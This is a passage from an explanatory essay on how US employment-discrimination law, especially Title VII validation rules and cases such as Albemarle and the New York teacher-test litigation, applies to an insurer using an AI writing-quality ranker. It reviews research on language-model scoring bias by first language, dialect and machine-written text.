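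The insurer's expert would probably argue that 0.20 is too low. Current employees have already been through a hiring process, so their scores are likely to be closer together than applicants' scores, and a narrow range of scores can hide a relationship. (Height says little about which professional basketball players are best, because nearly all of them are tall, but it says a lot about who becomes one.) Statisticians call this range restriction. If applicants' scores spread 1.5 times as widely as employees' scores, measured by the standard deviation, the usual correction is:

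corrected r = 1.5r ÷ √(1 − r² + 1.5²r²) = 0.30 ÷ √1.05 ≈ 0.29

On that figure the scores would account for about 9% of the variation in performance among applicants.

The correction for range restriction adds no new observations, so it does not make the result more statistically significant. It assumes that the same straight-line relationship holds among low scorers, including people the company never hired, whose work nobody has seen. It also assumes that the company used this score to select its employees. If the insurer hired its present staff by interview, before it had the ranker, its expert should use a different formula. The federal technical standards contain no formula for this correction but allow other professionally acceptable techniques, so the expert would have to defend the choice in court.

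At best, then, the insurer has shown that higher scorers tend to get slightly better ratings, which may not reflect good work. If supervisors reward elegant prose and pay little attention to whether customers understand the letters, the study has mostly compared two opinions about style. Unlike applicants, the employees also had secure jobs and years of practice with the company's letters when they wrote their statements.

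A single correlation for all 150 employees does not show that the score works as well for group B as for group A. Under the federal standards, a test may be unfair if one group typically scores lower but does not do correspondingly worse on the job. The agencies generally expect test developers, and employers with many people in a job, to check for this. The insurer may have too few employees to do so. If 30 of the 150 belonged to group B and the correlation among them was also 0.20, the confidence interval would run from about −0.17 to 0.52, which is too wide to be useful.

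Even a score that worked equally well for both groups would exaggerate the difference in their job performance. The insurer interviewed 30% of group A and 18% of group B. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, their averages are about 0.4 standard deviations apart. With a correlation of 0.29, that gap predicts a difference in job performance of only about 0.11 standard deviations. If the insurer could choose interviewees by their future performance and still took 30% of group A, it would take about 26% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.87 instead of 0.60. Much of the harm to group B therefore comes from how poorly the score predicts performance, and a significant t does not justify that part of the harm.

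### Ranking applicants

Evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking applicants by score. Under section 5 of the guidelines, if ranking has a greater adverse impact than a suitable pass mark would, the employer must have evidence that supports ranking in particular. For a test justified by its content, the employer must show that a higher score is likely to mean better job performance, and it can then rank the people who score above a minimum level. An insurer might reasonably turn away someone who cannot write a comprehensible sentence, but that doesn't show that the applicant with the most polished sentences will write the most useful letters.

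A criterion-related study supports a ranking more naturally, because the correlation describes the whole range of scores. But a correlation of 0.29 doesn't help much in choosing between applicants with similar scores. If two applicants' scores are half a standard deviation apart, the lower scorer would still be the better correspondent about 46 times in 100.

In *Guardians*, the Second Circuit accepted much of the content of New York City's police exam but not the way the city used scores to rank candidates. Thousands of candidates had almost the same score, and the city had not shown that a difference of a point or so meant anything.

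The insurer's best answer comes from the guidelines' rule on cutoff scores. A cutoff should normally match what people expect of an acceptable worker, but an employer that ranks applicants on a properly validated test may set it higher if applicants below the higher cutoff would have little or no chance of being hired. The insurer could say that it was going to interview only about 250 people. That argument works only if the ranking is valid, and the insurer is still supposed to consider the adverse impact.

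### Vendors' claims and borrowed studies

An employer that buys a hiring tool may have little evidence that it works beyond the vendor's claims. Under section 1607.9 of the guidelines, federal agencies do not accept a test's reputation, its publisher's promotional literature, figures on how often employers use it, or sellers' testimonials as evidence that it works. An employer also may not assume that a test measures something because of its name, so labeling a number a "writing-quality score" is not evidence that it measures writing quality.

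Section 7 of the Uniform Guidelines lets employers justify a test with someone else's validation study if the study meets the federal technical standards. Job analyses at both workplaces must show that the people studied did substantially the same major tasks as the employer's own workers. The study should also include a fairness study for each race, sex and ethnic group that makes up a significant part of the employer's labor market. An employer cannot rely on the study if some other difference between the two workplaces is likely to affect validity significantly.

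Suppose the ranker's vendor offers the insurer a study of 2,000 public relations writers. Both jobs involve writing, but press releases are meant to attract attention, while claims letters have to explain a decision accurately, often to someone who is upset. The insurer would need a job analysis showing that the work is much the same, which it probably couldn't produce. If the vendor had changed the model since the study, the insurer would also need evidence that the new version scores people the same way.

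### The paper mill's study

*Albemarle*, the 1975 paper mill case, shows how a study with significant correlations can still fail. About four months before trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the mill and designed a study that its managers carried out without him. The study covered 105 employees in ten groups of jobs. For each group, two supervisors who did not know the test scores compared the employees with one another and decided who did the better job. The psychologist then correlated these rankings with the employees' scores on the tests, including the Wonderlic.

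The Wonderlic came in two versions that were supposed to be interchangeable, but in four of the job groups only one version correlated significantly with the rankings, and in two others neither did. The U.S. Supreme Court said that such inconsistent results would not have justified the testing program even if the study had been otherwise sound.

Albemarle's study had other flaws. Nobody could tell what the supervisors meant by a "better job", or whether any two of them meant the same thing. Most of the employees studied were near the top of their lines of promotion, but the mill used the tests to choose people for entry-level work. The employees were also experienced and almost all white, while many of the applicants were young, inexperienced and black. The insurer's supervisors rated employees in a single job and did not see the test scores, which makes its study stronger than Albemarle's,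 but the company would still have to explain exactly what they were rating.

### A police test and the police academy

Washington, D.C., required police applicants to answer at least 40 of 80 questions correctly on Test 21, a federal test of vocabulary, reading and verbal ability. Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. Some Black applicants challenged the test under the Constitution because Title VII did not yet cover the city's police when the suit began.

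In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected the constitutional claim because the applicants had not proved a discriminatory purpose. It then considered validation under the rules that governed federal and city hiring. A study by the federal Civil Service Commission had found that people who scored higher on Test 21 did better in the academy's training courses. The appeals court had objected that this might show only that one written test predicts the results of another. The Supreme Court thought the link to training was enough, whether or not the test predicted how well someone would do as a police officer. It also thought recruits clearly needed some minimum verbal skill to get through the training. Two justices dissented.

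*Davis* helps employers less than it seems to, because the Court was not applying Title VII and the Uniform Guidelines came out two years later. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an employer that uses training results as its criterion must show that the training is relevant to the job, and the agencies look closely at any criterion that is a paper-and-pencil test. A police academy can probably show that its courses are relevant to police work, but an insurer that validated its applicant-ranking tool against a written quiz after a two-day induction would have a much harder time.

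### California's basic skills test

In 1983, California began requiring its public school teachers to pass the California Basic Educational Skills Test (CBEST) in reading, writing and mathematics. School librarians, counselors and administrators also had to pass it. At the time of the lawsuit, the writing part consisted of two essays. Two readers each scored both essays from 1 to 4, so the total ranged from 4 to 16. The standard pass mark was 12, but a candidate could offset a slightly lower mark in one part of the test with a higher mark in another.

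A group of black, Latino and Asian educators sued in 1992. According to their expert, 73.4% of white candidates passed on the first attempt, compared with 53.0% of Asian, 49.4% of Latino and 37.7% of black candidates. Orrick, the trial judge, found a disparate impact. The state argued that most people pass eventually, but he held that a candidate loses an opportunity each time she fails.

The state relied entirely on three content validation studies. In 1982, shortly before the first test, 289 people who worked in schools or trained teachers rated the reading and mathematics questions for relevance to teaching, and 44 teachers and college faculty reviewed the essay topics and responses. At least 70% of the raters considered 34 of the 40 reading questions crucial or important. In 1985, another 234 people reviewed the test, and 99% thought the writing skills it tested were very or moderately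 relevant.

The most thorough study came after the lawsuit had begun. Kathleen Lundquist interviewed 52 teachers, watched 18 of them at work, and surveyed thousands of teachers and administrators, about 1,330 of whom replied. She kept a skill only if at least 80% of respondents said it applied to their job and their average rating of its importance was high enough. By this standard she kept 25 of the 27 writing skills but only 10 of the 37 mathematics skills. The state was surprised and commissioned smaller panels, then restored nine more skills based on their work. The plaintiffs complained that a few dozen people had overruled more than 1,100 teachers, but Orrick thought the 80% rule had been unusually strict. For example, the ability to average test scores was eliminated because only 79.3% of respondents endorsed it.

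The state set the pass marks using results from the Angoff method, in which experts imagine a barely competent candidate and estimate how likely that person is to answer each question correctly. Adding up the estimates gives a suggested pass mark. The plaintiffs said the actual marks were political and pointed out that 45% of the working teachers who took the test failed it. Orrick found the marks reasonable and ruled for the state.

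On appeal in 1999, two of three judges held that Title VII did not apply to the test, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Association of Mexican-American Educators v. State of California*. Eleven judges then reheard the case. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *The Assoc. of Mexican Am. Educators v. State* (2000), the majority held that Title VII did apply but that the state had properly validated the test. The vote was seven to four, according to Blair's *Federal Court Upholds Calif. Licensing Exam* (2000).

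Orrick was not troubled by two studies that had found no relationship between CBEST scores and success as a teacher. He reasoned that the test set a minimum, and that nobody expects the written driving test to predict who will drive well. The analogy is fair up to a point, because a written test can screen out people who may be dangerous because they barely know the traffic rules, even if it can't predict how well everyone else will drive. But a minimum still needs a justification. If people who scored just below it would have taught as well as those just above it, the test excluded them without good reason. The state's evidence on that point consisted mainly of experts' judgments about a hypothetical candidate.

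### New York's teacher tests

New York State began requiring teachers to pass the Liberal Arts and Sciences Test in 1993 and replaced it with a revised version in 2004. Black and Latino applicants sued in 1996, and in 2003 Judge Constance Baker Motley upheld the original test after a trial of more than eight weeks. The Second Circuit sent the case back in 2006 because she had not applied the standard it set in *Guardians*. Under that standard, test makers must analyze the job suitably and show reasonable competence in writing the exam. The exam's content must be related to the job and representative of it, and the scoring must usefully identify people who can do the job better.

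Judge Kimba Wood, who had taken over the case, ruled against the original test in 2012 and the revised one in June 2015. Black and Latino applicants had passed the revised test at 54% to 75% of the white rate, depending on the year. Her main objection was that the test company had never identified any task that teachers perform. The company had started from a state task force's view that all teachers should understand the liberal arts, and had built the exam from the old test and descriptions of college courses.

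The company then asked teachers how important the exam's topics were, and most of the 320 who replied rated most of the topics highly. The city's expert, Chad Buckendahl, argued that this was enough. Wood disagreed, because people who rate only the topics on a list cannot show that something missing from the list matters more. In her example, teachers rated reading comprehension and logical reasoning highly, but leadership, which the survey left out, mattered more than both combined. The company's survey also included only 24 black teachers and 10 Latino teachers, too few to tell whether their answers differed from those of white teachers.

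The questions further weakened the city's case. They covered science, art and history, but Wood found that they needed hardly any outside knowledge and mostly tested reading comprehension, logic and problem solving. Because those abilities are useful in so many jobs, *Guardians* required her to examine the evidence especially carefully.

By then the state had switched to the Academic Literacy Skills Test, in which candidates answer questions about reading passages and write essays comparing two texts. Only 41% of black candidates and 46% of Hispanic candidates passed, according to JURIST's *Federal judge rules New York teacher exam not discriminatory* (2015). James Outtz, the neutral expert whom Wood had appointed, concluded that this test was invalid too, but Wood upheld it in August 2015. She found that it was job related, so she did not decide whether it had a disparate impact.

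New York had recently adopted detailed standards for teachers, along with the Common Core standards for what students should learn. Teachers of every subject now had to teach students to draw inferences from a text and support an argument with evidence, and the exam tested teachers on almost the same skills. Wood held that the standards could replace a job analysis. The state had just changed the job, so teachers already doing it could not yet have described the new parts. She also accepted the test company's use of a version of the Angoff method to set the pass mark.

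Wood did not think the company's work was good. Its contractor had listed 105 teaching tasks with the help of a 25-member panel, none of whom identified as black or Latino. Nine educators then linked reading and writing to 20 of the 34 tasks that the contractor considered critical. But they had not linked those tasks to the specific skills on the exam, and Wood thought that saying an exam tests "reading" and "writing" was about as informative as saying it tests "thinking". She wrote that without the state's standards, such flaws might have led her to reject the test. She warned that the situation might be unique, and that in most cases an employer would have to get its information about a job from people who do it.

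An obvious weakness in her reasoning is that an employer who writes a job description and then a test to match it can always make the test look job related. New York's standards deserved more trust because they governed what teachers actually had to do in class. An insurer could not justify a writing test by adding writing standards to its staff manual that its employees don't need for their work.

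The New York cases also show that an employer can be liable for a test it did not design. The state designed all three exams, but the Second Circuit held that the state was not the teachers' employer and dismissed it from the suit. New York City was therefore liable for the two unlawful tests, even though it could have lost about $7.5 billion a year in state funding if it had hired uncertified teachers. Wood thought this deeply unfair. As far as she knew, while the city was using the exams, it had not seen the records it needed to evaluate them. An employer that buys a hiring model may know just as little about how the vendor built it, but unlike New York City, it can ask for the validation records before buying the model.

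### Why some tests passed and others failed

| Test | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albemarle's tests (1975) | Erratic correlations with supervisors' rankings | Failed |
| Washington's police test (1976) | Correlation with results in police training | Passed |
| California's basic skills test (2000) | Educators' ratings of skills and questions, and a later job analysis | Passed |
| New York's liberal arts tests (2012 and 2015) | Teachers' ratings of topics chosen in advance | Failed |
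| New York's literacy test (2015) | Detailed state standards for teachers' work | Passed |

Statistical proof of better job performance did not decide these cases. Albemarle, the only employer in the table that relied on correlations between test scores and job performance, lost, while California won without any. Judges seem to prefer a careful explanation of why the job needs a skill to a poorly done correlation study.

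The tests that courts upheld all covered something people plainly had to do in the job or in training for it. Police recruits had to follow written lessons, and teachers had to teach reading and writing. New York's liberal arts tests covered knowledge that might well make someone a better teacher, but nobody had found out which parts of it teachers used.

The different outcomes in California and New York are harder to defend. In both states, the early evidence was largely educators' opinions about test content that others had already chosen. Judge Orrick accepted those opinions as a form of job analysis under the professional standards of the time, and thought it acceptable to survey teachers after writing a test. Judge Wood held that such a survey could not show which skills mattered most. By the time of its trial, California had a proper job analysis and had removed some mathematics from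 the test as a result. But the judges also applied different precedents, and New York's liberal arts tests might have had a better chance in the San Francisco court.

All of these employers used pass marks, and none of the rulings in the table upheld a ranking. Orrick could disregard the lack of any link between scores and good teaching only because California treated everyone above the mark alike. The insurer, however, treats a score of 80 as better than a score of 75, so it needs evidence that people who score 80 write better letters. To use California's argument, it would have to set a minimum score, show that people below it are unlikely to write an acceptable letter, and choose among everyone else without using their scores.

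## What writing-quality scores measure and whom they rank lower

Two products sold as writing-quality rankers can measure different things. One may reproduce the marks an English examiner would give, while another may pick out applicants who write like a company's current staff. The insurer has to know where its scores come from before it can defend its ranking. A score can reflect an applicant's dialect, her first language or the AI program she used, as well as how clearly she writes.

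### How a model produces a score

The most established way to score writing quality is to train a model on essays that people have marked. Developers of early scoring programs chose features, such as grammatical errors, and weighted them by statistics or expert judgment. A language model can learn from the text itself. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 480 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The training data paired each essay with the test's marking guide and the score that human raters had given it. The model then scored 12,100 essays on eight new topics. It put 78% of them in the same band (low, medium or high) as the human raters did and was off by two bands on only two essays.

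That is good agreement, but a model trained this way copies its raters' standards along with any prejudices they have. These raters were judging argumentative essays, so an employer that used the model would rank applicants by how well they do in an English exam.

A developer can instead train the model on an employer's own records. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined the websites of 18 companies selling hiring assessments and found that eight built them from data on a client's past and current employees. Most of these products used questions, games or video interviews, but the method also works for written statements. The client chooses what to predict, such as performance reviews or how long people stay. The client has no such data on people it rejected, so the model learns to look for applicants who resemble those already hired. If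 the insurer trained its ranker on past interview decisions, and its recruiters had disliked foreign-sounding phrases, the ranker would mark those phrases down even if no one had asked for that.

The quickest method is to give a general-purpose language model a rubric. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, did this with applications on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short remote jobs. They had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick mark each application 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the posting and understood the task. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear and mostly grammatical English, and a professional tone. Galdin and Silbert counted the job-specific marks double and scaled the total to run from 0 to 18:

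score = 18/28 × (2 × sum of the five job-specific marks + sum of the four general marks)

Full marks for English therefore add only 1.3 points to an application's score, compared with 2.6 for having read the posting. Reversing these weights would change how the same applications rank. Galdin and Silbert also compared the model's marks with human readers' marks on a small sample, and found that the model differed from a reader no more than two readers differed from each other.

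### What the score mixes together

Features of a text that aren't in the rubric can still affect the score a model gives it. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues had eleven language models write cover letters for fifty candidates for each of ten jobs (*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, 2026). Nine of those models then scored the letters from 1 to 10. The researchers measured 19 features of each letter and estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the score when the evaluator saw only the letter.

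A letter's closeness in meaning to the job advertisement counted most, nearly three times as much as ease of reading, which came second. All nine evaluators also gave higher scores to longer letters, more assertive language and longer words, even though long words usually make a text harder to read. Splitting a letter into more paragraphs lowered its score.

These features do not include accuracy. An evaluator that sees only a cover letter cannot tell whether the applicant managed a team of twelve. But an employee's letter that gives a customer the wrong reason for a refused claim is a bad letter, even if it is fluent.

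Clarity and idiom are also easy to confuse. The phrase "please do the needful" is grammatical and common in Indian English, and most customers could work out what it means. A ranker that marks down an Indian applicant for using it is partly measuring familiarity with American usage.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that language models rated confident interview answers higher than hedged ones with equivalent content. That could be the wrong preference when hiring claims correspondents, who should not tell a customer that something is covered when it only might be.

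### Writers with a different first language

The 12,100 essays in Gayed's study came in equal numbers from speakers of eleven languages, which makes them useful for comparing groups. Within each band assigned by human raters, the model scored speakers of European languages 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It moved 52% of the low-band essays by European-language writers into a higher band, but only 34% of those by East Asian writers.

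The last column below shows how far the model's scores for each language were above or below the average for essays that human raters placed in the same band.

| First language | Share of essays that human raters put in the top band | Model's score relative to others in the same band, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
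| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

Differences of this size matter in a ranking. In the last column, speakers of Hindi and Telugu, both Indian languages, differ by 0.39 standard deviations, about as much as the invented insurer's groups A and B.

Gayed offers two explanations for the gap. The bands are wide, so German speakers in the top band may have written better essays than Japanese speakers in the same band. Or the model's scores may depend on sentence patterns and typical errors that have little to do with what the test is meant to measure. The number of training essays from each language does not explain the gap, since Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost equal numbers of them.

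The table suggests that the first explanation is at least partly right. The languages come in almost the same order in both columns, as we would expect if groups with better essays overall also had better essays within each band. But the same pattern would appear if the human raters were prejudiced and the model had learned to exaggerate their prejudice. The first column also shows that most of the difference between groups existed before any machine scored an essay.

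Earlier research also found gaps between machine and human scores. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) studied an older scoring program for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, because its average scores differed notably from human raters' for some demographic groups. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on more than 25,000 student essays. The model often correctly identified whether the writer was a native speaker, and its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it did. This could reflect bias against writers it identified as non-native, but their essays may also have had the most unusual English, which is harder to score.

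*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) is more reassuring. It compared human and machine scores for several kinds of writing and found that eight language models' errors differed relatively little by race (Asian writers against others) or age. The gaps reached 5% for some models on commentaries and suggestions but were especially small for arguments and letters. The insurer's vendor could fairly cite this result, though race is only a rough stand-in for first language.

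In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), native Japanese speakers rated emails by non-native writers lower, above all for fluency. Language models did the same, but less strongly in some respects. An employer that replaced its ranker with recruiters reading every statement could therefore end up with a larger gap between native and non-native writers.

*Invisible Filters* (2025) is the only one of these comparisons to use job interviews. In it, GPT-4o scored anonymized transcripts from India below those from the United Kingdom on all four qualities it rated, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on three. The candidates gave their own answers, however, so some of the gap may come from what they said rather than how they said it.

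### Dialect

Researchers can test for dialect bias more cleanly, because they can write the same message in two dialects. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) showed that language models associated African American English with negative stereotypes that the models did not express when asked about African Americans directly. It also showed that the dialect of a text affected the models' decisions about its writer.

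Newer models show the same result. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 15 short introductions and 20 messages, each written in both standard American English and African American English. On average, they called the standard version professional in tone 77 percentage points more often. They judged its writer educated 69 points more often and worth hiring 31 points more often. All 19 models favored the standard version on all three questions.

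The tone result alone would not prove much, since many readers consider standard English more formal whatever they think of the writer. The hiring result is harder to justify because the two versions said the same things. However, Törnberg's texts combined more dialect features, such as "ain't" and double negatives, than most real applications do. Many people who speak African American English at home write cover letters in standard English. A ranker would probably penalize an applicant who used one or two such features less than these averages suggest, though the experiment did not measure that.

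Törnberg found the opposite pattern when he changed the name in a text and kept the dialect the same. All 19 models rated people with Black names more hireable than people with white names, by an average of three percentage points. He suspects that developers have trained their models against the kind of name discrimination that auditors usually look for. An insurer that tested its ranker by swapping names could therefore conclude that the ranker was fair to Black applicants and miss a large penalty for dialect. Removing names from the statements would not remove that penalty.

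The bias extends beyond American companies' models and beyond English. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), all ten models tested, which came from several parts of the world, linked African American English with more negative descriptions of a potential roommate. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports a similar bias in decisions about people who write in German dialects.

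*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that dialect bias grows when a model sees texts in two dialects together. A product that ranks applicants by comparing their statements in pairs could therefore disadvantage dialect speakers more than the insurer's ranker, which scores each statement separately.

### Disability

Evidence about disability is much thinner. Dyslexia often causes spelling mistakes, so a ranker that deducts marks for them would probably place many dyslexic applicants lower, unless they used a spell checker. A deaf applicant whose first language is American Sign Language might lose marks for idiom, and an autistic applicant might lose them for a blunt tone. These are reasonable inferences from how the scores work, not measurements. Raghavan and colleagues noted concerns about disabled applicants mainly when discussing software that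 reads emotions from faces, which is a different problem. An employer could find out more by scoring statements from people with these disabilities who already do the job well.

### The preference for machine-written text

Many applicants now write with the same kinds of models that employers use to score them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 resumes that people had written before generative AI became common and had several language models write their own versions. When comparing versions, most of the models strongly favored their own over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who had written their own resumes. The advantage was largest in business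 fields such as sales and accounting.

The models in that experiment, such as GPT-4o, mostly date from 2024. Pagan and colleagues tested newer ones, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and found that some still favored their own writing. When the evaluators were given a resume as well as the cover letter, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points higher out of 10, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own letters no advantage. The experiment included no human-written letters, so it does not show whether newer models favor machine-written text over human text as strongly as the older ones did.

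The evaluators also largely agreed about which models wrote the best letters. When they saw only the letter, they scored those by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above average and those by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that people can run on a laptop, 0.53 points below. When they could also see the resume, the largest advantage was only 0.12 points. The insurer's ranker scores only the statement, so the letter-only scores are more relevant here.

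To see how much the choice of model could change a shortlist, the researchers gave the weaker half of each group of fifty candidates letters by a high-scoring model and the stronger half letters by Llama 3.1 8B, the worst combination they tested. About two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the difference between the models. Random variation in the scores moved about two more, even when everyone used the same model. Applicants without money may be less exposed to this disadvantage than the researchers suggest, because several companies offer much better models free online.

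Neither experiment shows that the preference hurts a group that Title VII protects. Whether it does depends on who uses which tools. Someone who writes English as a second language may gain more than a native speaker from having a model draft her statement, so the preference could narrow the gap between the insurer's two groups. If people in group B were less likely to use AI, perhaps because they thought it was cheating, the preference would widen the gap.

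Employers can reduce the preference for machine-written over human-written resumes. Xu and colleagues cut it by 17% to 63%, depending on the model and the method, by either telling the evaluator to ignore where a resume came from or combining several models' votes.

### Does application writing still predict job performance?

Good writing may help an applicant by making her qualifications easier to understand, or by signaling ability, because careful and capable people tend to write better. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, call these the "clarity view" and the "signaling view". They tested both in a large experiment in an online labor market in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

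The researchers randomly gave about half of 480,948 new jobseekers a program that suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and style as they wrote their profiles. Among those who completed a profile and won the platform's approval, people with the program were 8% more likely to be hired in their first month (3.3% against 3.1%). Employers rated the two groups almost identically, at 8.84 and 8.835 out of 10. If writing had mainly been a sign of ability, the program should have led employers to hire worse workers, and the ratings should have shown a difference.

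This is good evidence for the clarity view, with two reservations. First, the program changed the writing only slightly, raising the share of correctly spelled words by about a tenth of a percentage point from 96.4%. Second, only about one in thirteen of the people hired with the program's help owed the job to it, so even a fairly large difference in the quality of their work would have had little effect on the group's average rating. The researchers calculated that these extra hires were unlikely to have been a full standard deviation worse, but they could have been worse by a smaller amount.

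In the experiment, people from countries where English is the main language spelled 98.4% of words correctly, compared with 96.0% for everyone else. The program closed about a tenth of that gap. A modern language model can remove nearly all spelling errors.

Galdin and Silbert found stronger support for the signaling view in applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, each extra point on their 18-point scale was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the person hired would finish the job and earn five stars. A difference of one standard deviation, which is typical between applicants, corresponded to about five percentage points. Employers valued a score one standard deviation higher as much as a bid $26 lower, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250.

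A vendor could correctly cite this as proof that a language model's score predicted performance in those years, but the relationship was weak. The score alone accounted for only about 1.3% of the variation in outcomes among the people employers hired, less than the 4% in the insurer's invented study. The score also wasn't mainly a measure of good writing. Employers valued the job-specific marks, while the general marks, which included grammar and tone, had no clear effect on whom they hired. Galdin and Silbert think tailored applications were informative because they took effort, and people who put effort into applying also put effort into the work.

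After language models spread, the score stopped predicting good work. Among 1,659 people hired in 2024, an extra point made no measurable difference to the chance of a five-star result, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect a third as large as before. Applications written with the website's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all applications before ChatGPT. Among those AI-written applications, the ones that took longer scored lower. Time spent on an application still predicted good work, but a higher score no longer indicated that the applicant had spent more time.

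In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Cui, Dias and Ye used more than five million cover letters for web programming and internet marketing jobs to study the April 2023 launch of that AI tool. They measured how closely each letter's wording matched the job posting. After the launch, the correlation between a close match and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and employers paid more attention to applicants' work history on the site. Experienced employers changed their behavior most.

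The two studies differ on how much damage this did. Galdin and Silbert simulated hiring with no information from written applications in a model of the market, and found that the most able fifth of workers won 19% fewer jobs while the least able fifth won 14% more. Cui and colleagues measured actual outcomes over about five months and found no change in the overall rate of hiring or of completed jobs. Employers may have relied on work history instead, but most new applicants to an insurer would not have one in a comparable form.

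How applicants use AI may still provide some information about them. Cui and colleagues found that applicants were more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing the AI tool's draft. An offer is not proof of good work, but editing AI drafts well is a useful skill for correspondents who will use AI in the job. A ranker given only the final text cannot distinguish an applicant who corrected a poor draft from one who submitted a good draft unread.

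All of this field evidence comes from freelancers, mostly in jobs that involve little writing. The relationship could be stronger for claims correspondents, because a person's own writing is closer to their daily work. That would help the insurer only if applicants wrote their own statements. The 150 employees in its study had little reason to use AI because their jobs did not depend on the result, but an applicant writing at home has a strong reason to use it. The correlation of 0.20 between the employees' scores and their performance may therefore be very weak evidence about applicants.

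## The business necessity argument for ranking applicants by writing quality

Courts have not yet worked out how business necessity applies to AI hiring tools. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), a law firm's note for employers, still described an "absence of settled precedent" in August. Judge Lin has not ruled on whether Workday's features are job related, and the rulings on teacher and police tests concerned exams, not a model's assessment of a personal statement. The argument below is therefore about how judges might apply existing precedents.

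The insurer's best defence is to show that its correspondents do a lot of important writing, that the 300-word statement calls for the same kind of writing, that applicants with higher scores do better work, and that it has a good reason to rank applicants instead of setting a minimum score. A strong correlation between scores and performance could make up for a poor match between the statement and the job, because a criterion-related study does not require a test to resemble the work. But the insurer's correlation is only 0.20, so it has to show the other three points as well.

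### The writing that correspondents do

Suppose the insurer watches 20 correspondents at work for two weeks and surveys the rest. It finds that they spend 55% of their time on letters and most of their remaining time reading claim files and policies. The average correspondent sends 25 letters a day. Few jobs involve more writing, so the insurer starts with a stronger business necessity argument than most employers would.

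An applicant's lawyer would ask what kind of writing this is. If 18 of the 25 letters consist of paragraphs the company's lawyers have already approved, the correspondent mainly has to choose the right paragraphs and fill in the details, which a clumsy writer could do very well. The insurer can answer that the other seven letters deal with unusual claims and angry customers, and that a bad letter can lead to a lawsuit. This is a good answer if the job analysis rated tasks by importance as well as by time.

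If correspondents use an AI program to draft those seven letters, their job is to check each draft against the claim file and correct it. A writing score does not measure whether an applicant would catch a clear draft that gives the wrong reason for refusing a claim, which is more dangerous than an unclear draft. The insurer could argue that people who write well notice unclear drafts more quickly, and they probably do. If the insurer did its job analysis before it introduced the program, it should do another, because the old one describes work that its staff no longer do.

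### From a personal statement to a claims letter

According to the EEOC's *Select Issues*, an archived guidance document on hiring algorithms, an employer's test must evaluate skills "as related to the particular job in question", not just measure them in general. This is essentially the rule from *Griggs*, and it is a problem for the insurer because applicants writing about themselves don't have to find facts in a file, apply a policy's wording or give bad news.

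The insurer could reply that both kinds of writing require clear sentences in a sensible order, but this similarity supports setting a minimum score better than it supports ranking applicants.

The insurer would do better to change the exercise. It could give every applicant the same invented claim file and ask for a 300-word letter refusing part of the claim. The ranker could then give marks for stating the correct reason and for telling the customer how to appeal. The insurer would be defending a test that samples the work itself, like a typing test for typists, and would mainly have to show that the ranker marks letters as experienced correspondents would.

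An employer that uses a better exercise must still answer the objection that the score rewards polish. A native speaker would phrase "We are regretting to inform you that your policy is not covering flood damage" differently, but customers would understand it. "Your policy may not respond to this loss" is idiomatic in the insurance business but much less clear. If the ranker scores the second sentence higher, it is rewarding something the job does not require.

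The insurer can test this directly by showing volunteers a few hundred letters and asking them what the company had decided and what they could do next. If people understood the high-scoring letters better, the company would have good evidence that the score measures clarity. If they understood high- and low-scoring letters equally well, the company could only argue that customers prefer polished letters. Ogletree Deakins' *Workplace Language Rules and the EEOC's Renewed Focus* (2026) warns employers who want to require English at work that customer preferences are typically not a legitimate business reason under Title VII.

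### Linking scores to good work

The insurer's study compared scores with supervisors' ratings, which may reward style. The insurer could instead count how often customers call back to ask what a letter meant. Senior correspondents may get the hardest claims, so it would have to compare letters about similar claims. Even a small but reliable drop in such calls would probably impress a judge more than another set of opinions.

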